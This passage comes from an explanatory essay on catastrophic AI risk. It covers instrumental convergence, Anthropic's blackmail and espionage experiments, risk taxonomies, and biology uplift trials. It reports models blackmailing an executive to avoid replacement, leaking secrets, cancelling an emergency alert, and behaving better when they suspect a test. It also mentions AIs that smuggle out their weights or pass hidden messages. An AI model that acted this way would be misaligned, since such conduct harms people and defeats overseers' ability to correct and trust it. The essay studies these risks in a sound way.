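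Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that realistic dangers involve long sequences of choices, and that Gallow's brief treatment of such sequences doesn't contradict instrumental convergence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that his results assume we know nothing about the AI's goals. We do know something about them, because companies train AI for particular kinds of work. That knowledge can support either side, since training might give an AI the modest goals its developers want or long-running goals that make power useful. Cappelen and colleagues also think an AI might want power but not enough to destroy humanity for it, much as states seek power without destroying every competitor.

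Gallow's argument seriously weakens the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building superintelligent AI, but it does much less to weaken the more modest claim that an agent with a long task ahead has some reason to keep running.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the claim that an agent has reason to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal hasn't failed to take the means to it, because by then it no longer has that goal. That may show that giving up a goal isn't irrational, but an agent that compares futures by its present goal will still prefer the one in which it keeps that goal. This is roughly why Gallow finds a bias towards goal preservation.

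### Habits instead of goals

All these arguments assume an agent that maximises something, and perhaps trained AI systems don't. A common training method rewards a system when it does well and strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward. This might produce a bundle of habits, each triggered by a certain kind of situation, with no single goal behind them. The reward would have shaped the system's habits without becoming its goal, and the system might seek power only in situations that trigger a habit of doing so.

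Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take this seriously but think it removes less danger than it seems to. Training can produce a system that plans, and planning is so useful that they expect it in any generally intelligent AI. Habits can be dangerous too. If taking extra passwords often helped an agent finish its tasks in training, it may keep taking them without reasoning about why power is useful.

The two views predict different behaviour. A maximiser would seek power wherever that served its goal and nowhere else. An agent acting from habit would be less consistent, sometimes missing a good opportunity to gain power and sometimes taking power that served no purpose. Only experiments can show which description fits a given system.

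### Blackmail in the laboratory

In the best-known experiment, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), 16 leading models from several developers each played "Alex", an agent that handles email for a fictional company. In the main version, Alex was told to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive called Kyle was about to replace Alex with a model that shared this outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair. Nobody suggested blackmail, but the emails implied that honest persuasion had failed and that Kyle's superiors were out of reach.

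Anthropic then took the two pressures apart. In one version it gave the model no goal and described the successor as having the same priorities. In a separate espionage scenario it guaranteed the model's position but kept the clash of goals, and a supposed rival company that shared the model's goal asked for secret defence blueprints. These are the percentages of 100 runs in which a selection of the models misbehaved:

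| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

When Anthropic removed both pressures, no model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick leaked the blueprints in a single run.

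Instrumental convergence predicts the blackmail under both pressures, since Alex couldn't serve American interests after its replacement. The blackmail under threat of replacement alone is harder to explain. By Bostrom's reasoning, an agent should have little reason to resist a successor that shares its priorities. GPT-4.1 fits this prediction, with its blackmail rate dropping from 80 per cent to zero, but Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86 per cent of runs. Some models wrote that they couldn't verify the successor's priorities, which is a sound instrumental reason. Others just declared self-preservation critical, which looks more like habit than instrumental reasoning. The leaks show models using harmful means but not seeking power, because Anthropic had made clear that leaking would gain the model no influence in the company.

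Anthropic also ran the espionage scenario on Claude Opus 4 with eight goals, in four opposing pairs. The model leaked at least some of the time under every goal, so the behaviour didn't depend on any particular one. But the rate varied widely with the goal the operator chose, from 84 per cent for a goal about individual autonomy to 2 per cent for putting ethical principles first.

Anthropic also reduced the harmful behaviour by adding instructions not to endanger people, use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information. Under both pressures, these instructions cut Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent and its leaking rate from 96 to 75 per cent. An operator who omits them, through malice or carelessness, gets the higher rates.

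In a more extreme version, Kyle was stuck in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94 per cent of runs, GPT-4.5 Preview in 7 per cent and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none.

These rates don't measure how often deployed agents blackmail people, because Anthropic repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two of its own models misbehave more and deliberately ruled out the ethical options. At the time, a year before the Hugging Face break-in, it knew of no such case in real use. The models date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

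The models may also have been playing a role, since an affair, a deadline and an incriminating email make a familiar plot. Anthropic acknowledges a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the affair because details in a story are usually there for a reason. The runs without pressure count against the simplest version of this explanation, because they included the same compromising information and no model used it. But they don't rule out role-playing, since a character with no motive wouldn't commit blackmail in a story either. Role-playing would make it harder to predict when an agent will misbehave, and the threat would still harm the executive who receives it.

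A model might also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic ran the blackmail scenario 500 times, asking Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. The model blackmailed in only 6.5 per cent of the runs where its output stated that the scenario was an evaluation (64.8 per cent of all runs), compared with 55.1 per cent of those where its output stated that the scenario was real (21.4 per cent of all runs).

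This suggests that the model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, which would mean that tests like this one understate the danger. It isn't proof, because Anthropic couldn't assign beliefs to the model at random, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision. Perhaps the model called the scenario real in the runs where it was most absorbed in the story. Either way, if a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

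## How do researchers tell misuse from misalignment, and where do the tests fail?

Anthropic could classify its blackmail results as misalignment because it had written Alex's instructions and knew that they didn't include blackmail. People investigating a real incident may not know what the operator ordered or what the developer wanted. Even if they know both, they still need a rule for classifying the case. Researchers have proposed several rules, which largely agree when a hacker orders an AI agent to attack a network. The rules conflict, or provide no answer, when a malicious person and a disobedient AI are both involved, or when a company sees the danger and goes ahead anyway.

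### Sorting by cause

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorts dangerous AI systems by what made them dangerous and when. Someone may have done it on purpose or by mistake, something in the environment may have altered the system, or the system may have altered itself. Each of these can happen before or after deployment, which makes eight categories. A programmer who sabotages an AI while building it belongs under "on purpose, before deployment". A hacker who reverses the goal of a cancer-curing AI, so that it tries to cause as many cancers as it can, belongs under "on purpose, after deployment". (Cosmic rays have a category too, since one could flip the single bit that keeps a system friendly.)

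Knowing when the cause of harmful behavior arose is useful because testing before release may find sabotage or a badly chosen goal, but it can't find an order given later.

The causes are harder to keep apart. Yampolskiy lists a drive for dominance as a design mistake made before deployment. He puts an AI that kills people to protect itself under mistakes after deployment, and an AI that needs ever more resources as it improves itself under "independently". All three are forms of the power-seeking that Omohundro predicted. Yampolskiy acknowledges that most problems fit several categories, and says he put each one where it was most likely to occur. He also lists an AI that correctly enforces the Islamic State's religious law as a mistake, because people in the West might consider it malevolent, but its designers got what they wanted and so made no mistake.

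His main conclusion is that an AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because its builder can give it every other kind of fault as well. This conclusion doesn't depend on the categories, and it seems right if malicious builders are about as capable as everyone else.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses a similar list of causes but leaves out the timing. Its four sources of risk are malicious use (an intentional cause), an AI race (structural), organisational failures (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). In an AI race, competition pushes companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems, although this is in nobody's interest. A rogue AI pursues goals against our interests.

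If someone deliberately releases a rogue AI, however, Hendrycks and colleagues count it as malicious use, and they give ChaosGPT as an example. Some of the people they list who might do this are not malicious. Some think AI is humanity's rightful heir, and others may become so attached to a chatbot companion that they demand its freedom. The same agent would therefore count as malicious use if an admirer released it and as a rogue AI if it escaped by itself. This distinction makes sense for preventing an escape, but it doesn't help anyone catch the agent afterwards.

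Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI across society. They put loss of control under malfunctions, alongside false information and faulty code, which reflects what they call the more common concern, misalignment. But they also discuss an AI that undermines human control because someone ordered it to, and that AI isn't malfunctioning. A reader who looks only under malicious use will therefore miss cases such as an extortion gang deploying an agent that nobody can call back.

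Their definition of misalignment also varies with context. An AI can be misaligned with its developers, its users, a particular community or society as a whole. If the standard is society, an AI that obeys a terrorist is misaligned, and every case of serious misuse is also misalignment.

### Harm without a culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that most people in the field divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives. Accidents meant AI behaving in ways nobody intended, so the category includes misalignment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and so on the person who misused the system or the system that went wrong.

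They suggest imagining that one party had behaved differently, for example that the malicious person had no access to the AI or that the engineer was more careful. If the danger would have been about as great anyway, its causes are structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The timetables interlocked, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped cause and widen the war. Nobody misused the trains, which worked as designed. AI could create similar pressure to escalate between nuclear powers, even if no AI fired a weapon. If it helped one country find another's hidden missile submarines, the second country might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing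 its ability to retaliate.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed structure as an extra perspective because structural pressure can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

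Google DeepMind later made structural risk a separate category. Shah and colleagues count a harm as structural only if no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented it. Switching the brake back on would have prevented the Uber crash, so by their definition the crash wasn't structural, even though competition explains much of what happened. Treating structure as a perspective rather than a category seems more useful here, because someone near the end of the chain of events could nearly always have acted differently.

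### Who is the adversary?

DeepMind's scheme has four areas, and it differs from the others in asking which party, if any, has bad intent.

| Area | Definition | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | "The user intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm", when this is "against the intent of the developer" | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | "The AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer" | The AI is an adversary |
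| Mistakes | A short sequence of the AI's outputs directly causes harm, but the AI "did not know" that this would happen and the developer did not intend it | The world is complex |
| Structural risks | Harms from "multi-agent dynamics" that no single change to a person or an AI system would have prevented | Incentives and culture |

The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on what the AI knows, and Shah and colleagues use "know" unusually broadly. An AI "knowingly" causes harm if it does so for intrinsic reasons that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI could in principle predict, so it has to be present in the system or its training. A factor that researchers could detect with a probe, a small program trained to read a model's internal activity, counts even if the AI cannot put it into words.

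A program that rejects loan applications because part of it responds to the applicant's ethnic group is therefore misaligned, even if nothing in it resembles a wish to discriminate. A trading AI is also misaligned if it believes its frauds are legitimate after training that rewarded profits and punished insider trading only when someone caught it. But an AI that tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral, because the reason for the harm is extrinsic and lies in the user's surroundings.

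This approach avoids arguments about machine minds because an investigator asks where the cause of the harm is, not what the AI believes. But the border between mistakes and misalignment is still unclear in places. Shah and colleagues class it as a mistake when an AI fails to recognise sarcasm and recommends glue for keeping cheese on a pizza. They also count incorrect training data as an intrinsic reason, so the same advice would seem to be misalignment if the AI had learned it from a joke in its training data.

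They also argue that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment, whereas the other areas require looking at how people use it. That can't be quite right, because their definition refers to the developer's intent, which isn't inside the model. Suppose two companies train identical trading programs that commit fraud, but only one company intended this. Only the other company's program is misaligned, and examining the two programs couldn't reveal which one it is.

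The fraudster's program shows a larger gap in the four areas, which leave out harm that the developer intends. Suppose a regime trains its own AI to find and kill members of a minority, and the AI does so. This is neither misuse nor misalignment, because nobody has acted against the developer's intent. It isn't a mistake, because the AI knew what would happen and the developer wanted it. It isn't structural, because the regime could have prevented the killing by deciding against it. Yet if a dissident broke in and ordered the same AI to wreck the regime's weapons factories, that would be misuse.

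Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas are not exhaustive. Their definition of misuse depends on what the developer wants, so it leaves out harm that developers intend. This gap matters most to governments, because developers are among the people they have to watch. The simplest fix is to count any deliberate use of AI to cause harm as misuse, whoever does it.

That would also help with open-weight models. Shah and colleagues count people who modify an AI for harmful purposes as users who misuse it. But someone who retrains a downloaded model thoroughly enough has arguably become its developer, which makes his harmful intent the developer's intent. Under DeepMind's wording, his actions might then no longer count as misuse.

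### Four cases

The table applies the five schemes to a simple case and three harder ones. Shah and colleagues themselves classify the hacker and the recruiting AI, but most of the other entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Scheme | A hacker orders an agent to attack a network | Hinton's scenario: a dictator's robots start to seek power | A misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its weights | A company knowingly releases an unsafe system |
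|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | On purpose, after deployment | On purpose, but the power-seeking is a mistake | By mistake, then on purpose | By mistake, although the company knew |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Misuse, then accident, perhaps because of an arms race | Accident, then misuse | Accident, with structural causes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Malicious use, then rogue AI | Rogue AI, then malicious use | AI race and organisational failure |
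| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | No area for the killing he ordered, if he developed the robots; misalignment for the power-seeking | Misalignment and misuse | Misalignment, mistake or structural risk, depending on what goes wrong |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malicious use, then malfunction | Malfunction, then malicious use | Malfunction or systemic risk |

Hinton's scenario and the recruiting AI both need two labels. This is not a serious problem if the labels describe individual steps in a case rather than the whole case. For mixed cases, Shah and colleagues recommend combining the defences from each area, though they add that some of these cases may need defences of their own.

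The order of the steps also matters. Hinton's scenario starts with the dictator, so if someone deposes him in time, there are no robots to seek power. But an AI trying to escape can look for another accomplice if the police arrest the first. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine rogue AIs hiring people to do physical work and guard their hardware, and offering weapons technology to countries in return for protection. Some of the people they hired might not know they were working for an AI, so a rogue AI could get a lot of human help without recruiting anyone malicious.

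The labels for the company's decision vary the most, and they leave out the most important fact, that the company knew its system was unsafe. "By mistake" and "malfunction" both suggest that the danger surprised the engineers.

### People who accept the harm

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) defines misuse as a bad outcome that the people involved wanted, misalignment as one that the AI wanted and its creators didn't, and an accident as one that nobody in power wanted but that happened through error. She argues that bad outcomes can also come from people who get something they want at others' expense. She imagines a businessman, Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI that plans business strategy. His business will thrive if he buys it and struggle if he doesn't. Bob suspects that if this sort of thing continues, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years.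 He buys it anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles even when their owners believe that climate change will be a catastrophe.

Eventually the AI systems devote all the resources in the universe to a host of thriving twenty-first-century businesses. This looks like misalignment because it satisfies the AIs' strange values. But it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which sounds like misuse to Grace. It may also have been an accident by the lawmakers who left the decision to Bob. She concludes that several parties' choices can together produce an outcome, so it may make no sense to trace it to one party's values. She thinks such combined choices are a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

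Bob is a misuser only in a loose sense. One test is whether he would be disappointed if the harm never happened. The hacker would be disappointed if the network survived, but Bob, who foresees the harm without aiming at it, would be delighted if the AI made him rich and then left the universe alone. His refusal to buy the AI would also achieve very little if all his competitors bought it, so the danger is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. Grace still has a good point, because calling the danger structural doesn't make the AI any less misaligned or the buyers any less aware of what they were doing.

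Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects that "misuse" suggests a supervillain who wanted the disaster, while "accident" suggests that nobody could have predicted it, which excuses developers who ignored an obvious danger. He thinks the large majority of existential risk (x-risk) from AI is structural, as with climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and negligently unless regulation stops them, and he considers this normal for any technology that can do great harm to outsiders. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

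Much of the discussion under Krueger's post was about the word "accident". John Wentworth associated it with industrial accidents, where the risk was often painfully obvious and nobody dealt with it. Rohin Shah, who later became the lead author of DeepMind's paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that sounded like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. But Olivier Coutu reported that road-safety specialists are abandoning "accident" because it implies that nobody is to blame. The disagreement matters little, since "unintended" could be used instead, and Krueger thought it would probably be better in most cases.

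Steven Byrnes raised a more serious difficulty. He asked what Krueger would call the difference between an AI killing everyone when the people who switched it on wanted that and an AI doing so when they didn't. Byrnes needs a word for this difference because newcomers tend to assume he is worried about people who want everyone dead, however often he tells them otherwise. Rob Bensinger agreed that the distinction is natural, even if the usual terms aren't ideal. Krueger replied to Byrnes that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and asked Bensinger whether "intend" meant seeking an outcome or merely being able to predict it.

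Krueger's question to Bensinger shows where they were talking past each other. Whether anyone wanted the harm is a separate question from whether anyone knew of the risk and went ahead. Criminal law also separates the two, which is why killing someone on purpose and killing someone through recklessness are usually different crimes. Uber's engineers didn't want anybody to die, but they knew that the brake was off. An investigator who records only one of these facts either leaves out what the engineers knew or makes them sound like murderers.

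Byrnes eventually agreed that accident and misuse don't cover every case. His example was a war in which each side tells its AI to win, even at the cost of killing bystanders, and together the two AIs kill everyone. Both AIs do the kind of thing their generals wanted, and neither country is necessarily a malicious actor.

Bensinger also proposed a rule for mixed cases. If someone tries to become a dictator but fails to align his AI, that counts as an accident, because what he wanted doesn't matter if he is completely unable to achieve it. Hinton's scenario would then be an accident too. The rule is reasonable if the AI goes on to kill everyone, since the result is the same as if a careless company had built it, but it works badly for smaller catastrophes. Putin's robots might kill many Ukrainians on his orders before they stopped obeying him, and stopping Putin would have saved those people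 no matter how badly he had aligned the robots.

### Misaligned coalitions

Richard Ngo suggests dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research he did at OpenAI, he argues that the distinction suited AI systems that people used as tools. A person misuses an agent by telling it to act by itself. After that, it looks much like an agent that went wrong without being told to, and the two cases differ mainly in "the very first bit". For example, if the hospital's network agent starts copying itself onto other hospitals' machines, the records on those machines may look the same whether or not a gang ordered it.

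Ngo argues that the technical work overlaps too:

| Work against misalignment | Work against misuse | The common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor what the AI does | Monitor what users do with the AI | Both need much of the same monitoring equipment |
| Detect an AI that behaves well until it changes its mind | Detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in the AI | Some rare input makes the AI behave completely differently |
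| Stop AIs from passing each other hidden messages | Stop users from jailbreaking the AI | Someone or something gives the AI an input that leads it to do harm |

For governments, Ngo thinks it matters more who the actor is. He points out that most of the worst biological weapons probably come from states, although people who discuss these weapons as a misuse problem usually imagine terrorists with an open-weight model. The terrorist scenario is a reason to restrict such models. But states will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes it, so open-weight models might do more to help the defenders. The threat from misalignment also depends on the actor. A misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that a major military has deployed throughout its forces.

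He therefore proposes a new unit, the "misaligned coalition", meaning any group of people and AI systems "attempting to grab power in illegitimate ways". His examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. He argues that we usually don't need to know whether the people or the AIs are in charge. He would distinguish coalitions mainly by size, because people who worry about small ones fear that AI will spread too widely, while people who worry about large ones fear that it will be too concentrated. He admits that he has no clear classification beyond that.

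The proposal handles mixed cases well. It treats the escaping AI and its accomplice as one coalition, so the police can start work without first deciding which is using the other. It also fills the gap DeepMind leaves, because a regime and its obedient AI can be a misaligned coalition even though the AI is perfectly aligned with its developer. And it suits network defenders, who must shut out an intruding agent regardless of who sent it.

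But the definition covers only people and AIs that seek power. Some of Bengio's genocidal few might try to kill everyone with a virus, without wanting to rule anyone. The definition largely leaves out the negligence that worries Krueger most, since Bob isn't seeking power and Uber's engineers weren't either. The word "illegitimate" is also a problem, because in a civil war each side may regard the other's army as a misaligned coalition, and Ngo's definition doesn't settle who is right.

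Knowing who is in charge also helps break up a coalition between a gang and an AI. Criminals fear prison and sometimes betray each other for a reward, but if the AI is in charge, arresting them leaves it running. A gang that is in charge can replace an AI that has been switched off.

The "very first bit" matters most to developers, because it is often the easiest point at which to intervene. When a gang asks an agent to attack a hospital, the harmful intent may be visible in the request, and the developer can refuse it and close the account. When the hospital's own team makes an ordinary request, the developer has no such warning, even if the agent later locks the team out. The difference is much smaller when a gang runs an open-weight model on its own computers, since the developer never sees the request and has no account to close. Ngo's grouping is therefore more useful to police and network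 defenders, who usually arrive after the first step, than to developers who host their own models and can see that step as it happens.

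## How could people use AI to cause a catastrophe?

Ngo's advice to look at who the actor is is especially useful for understanding misuse. A lone killer, a government with a weapons laboratory and a general planning a coup may all intend serious harm, but each lacks something different, so AI would help each in a different way.

| Actor | How many there are | What they already have | What AI could add |
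|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals and small groups | Billions of people, very few of whom want mass harm | Usually little money or training | Skill |
| States | About 200 | Laboratories, armies and money | Rare expertise and speed |
| Insiders, such as heads of government, generals and leaders of AI companies | A few in each country | Command over powerful institutions | Staff who never refuse |

People who might use AI to cause a catastrophe have different aims. A government usually wants something from its victims, and other countries can bomb its cities if it attacks. A would-be dictator needs people left to rule. Some lone killers only want to kill, and there isn't much anyone can threaten them with.

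### One in a million

Few people today have both the ability and the desire to cause a catastrophe. Learning to work with dangerous viruses, for example, takes years, and people who have done it usually have a career to lose. Most people who would like to kill thousands of strangers have never worked in a laboratory. AI could weaken this protection by giving novices the instruction and experienced advice they lack.

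In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom calls a world vulnerable if, roughly, there is some level of technology at which civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation by default. One of his examples is home biology tools that would let anybody with basic training kill millions. His argument also assumes that police can't reliably stop people in advance, that countries can't reliably act together, and that human motives vary a great deal. In an essay that Mind Matters (2021) quotes, Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe write of "the apocalyptic residual", a group much the same as Bengio's genocidal few but also including extortionists.

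Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of capable people matters so much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a million people are able to attempt a catastrophic attack, that one in a million of them intends to, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is then

1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 0.1

If each person's intentions and luck are independent of everyone else's, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 10 per cent. In the next table, the rate of intent stays the same but more people have access.

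| Capable people | Attempts that succeed | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 million as before, plus 9 million novices | 1 in 10, but 1 in 100 for the novices | 0.19 | 17% |

The bottom row is probably the most realistic, since the people AI newly enables would be worse at this than trained biologists. Researchers can try to measure how much worse.

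Nobody knows the real values. The rate of intent might well rise as access widens, because long training puts off many angry and impulsive people. The assumption that attackers succeed or fail independently is also doubtful. If they all relied on the same AI's advice, they might all succeed or all fail. Suppose the advice has a one-in-ten chance of working for everyone and otherwise works for nobody. With 100 million capable people, the chance of a catastrophe would then be only about 10 per cent, but the expected number of successes would still be ten, because about a hundred attacks would succeed if the advice worked.

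In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns that relying heavily on governance has its own dangers. His doubt about the general trend is reasonable, since Bostrom's argument is conditional and doesn't establish that any particular technology makes mass killing easy. For AI and biology, though, there is now some direct evidence.

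### What the biology trials found

Researchers measure AI's help as uplift, which is how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with using only other available tools. The comparison is necessary because a lot of dangerous information was on the internet long before chatbots existed.

Controlled studies in 2024 found little evidence that chatbots help people plan biological attacks. The research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan attacks, some with a chatbot and the web and others with the web alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists the result as no significant difference (p = 0.64). In OpenAI's 2024 trial, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students, participants who used GPT-4 scored slightly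 better, but the effect wasn't significant either. Both results are now out of date because the models tested are several generations old. Some of RAND's teams also lost time because their chatbots refused to help.

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and people with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Each group had only eight to ten members, so a few unusually good or bad participants could have moved these figures a lot. Still, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because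 testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

A larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several leading AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

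The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities. The study also has ordinary weaknesses, since participants knew which group they were in and a few found some of the test questions online. Its biggest limitation is that all the work took place on a screen, so it did not test whether novices could do the lab work needed to make a virus.

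The best evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks and without being taught how, both groups used a harmless substitute to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

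Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. The difference is one person (four against five), so it could easily be chance. The result surprised many. OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to one of the trial's co-authors, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026). Yet participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

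The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected. With so few successes, it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, began more of them and got further through the steps. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with either no effect or a substantial one, but they make a tenfold effect from those models very unlikely.

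In the illustration above, a 1.4-fold rise in the success rate would raise the chance of an attack from about 10 to 13 per cent. Ten times as many capable people would raise it to 63 per cent. The modest help AI gives each person may therefore matter less than the number of people it encourages to try, and a trial with paid volunteers can't measure that number.

In November 2026, a new analysis of the same trial changed the explanation for the failures. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the participants' chats and notebooks with colleagues from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They looked at one task that began with choosing materials and a method, which a person can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 members of the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 29 had used a combination that could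 have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Bad advice was therefore a bigger obstacle than it had seemed, and poor lab technique was a smaller one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025.

This makes it likely that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift, but nobody has published one of comparable size. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial from November 2026 in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The comparison group used Kimi K3, a model from another company, so the trial tested whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from existing AI. It couldn't show how much either model helps beyond what the internet already provides. It also involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant.

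### How do developers judge their own models?

Developers now rely heavily on expert judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

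Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold, partly as a precaution, but not the higher one. It asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with a version of the model that had few safeguards, and to rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

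The reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, gave numbers that turned out to be guesses, and understated practical obstacles until someone challenged it. People who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors. A lone beginner would be more likely to miss an error and continue with it, which fits the results of the Active Site trial.

Another exercise suggests that AI is narrowing the gap between generalists and specialists. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The two teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from those of the other three teams. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the AI model. Five teams are too few to support firm conclusions,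 and every participant was already a biologist or an AI expert.

These assessments deserve some weight, because Anthropic has a commercial reason to find its models safe and still reported a danger. But they depend on the opinions of a few people, and Anthropic published no independent assessment of the biological results alongside them.

### Materials, practice and defenders

Even with excellent advice, an attacker has to obtain materials, do the practical work and avoid attracting attention. The Active Site trial gave participants an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, but only about 6 per cent of them finished the core tasks. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) mentions a similar limit in British tests, where models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start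 to finish.

Some biologists think people overestimate how much the need for practical skill limits biological misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object to treating everything a laboratory worker knows as one large barrier. A beginner can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and note that American universities awarded about 131,500 biology degrees in 2022.

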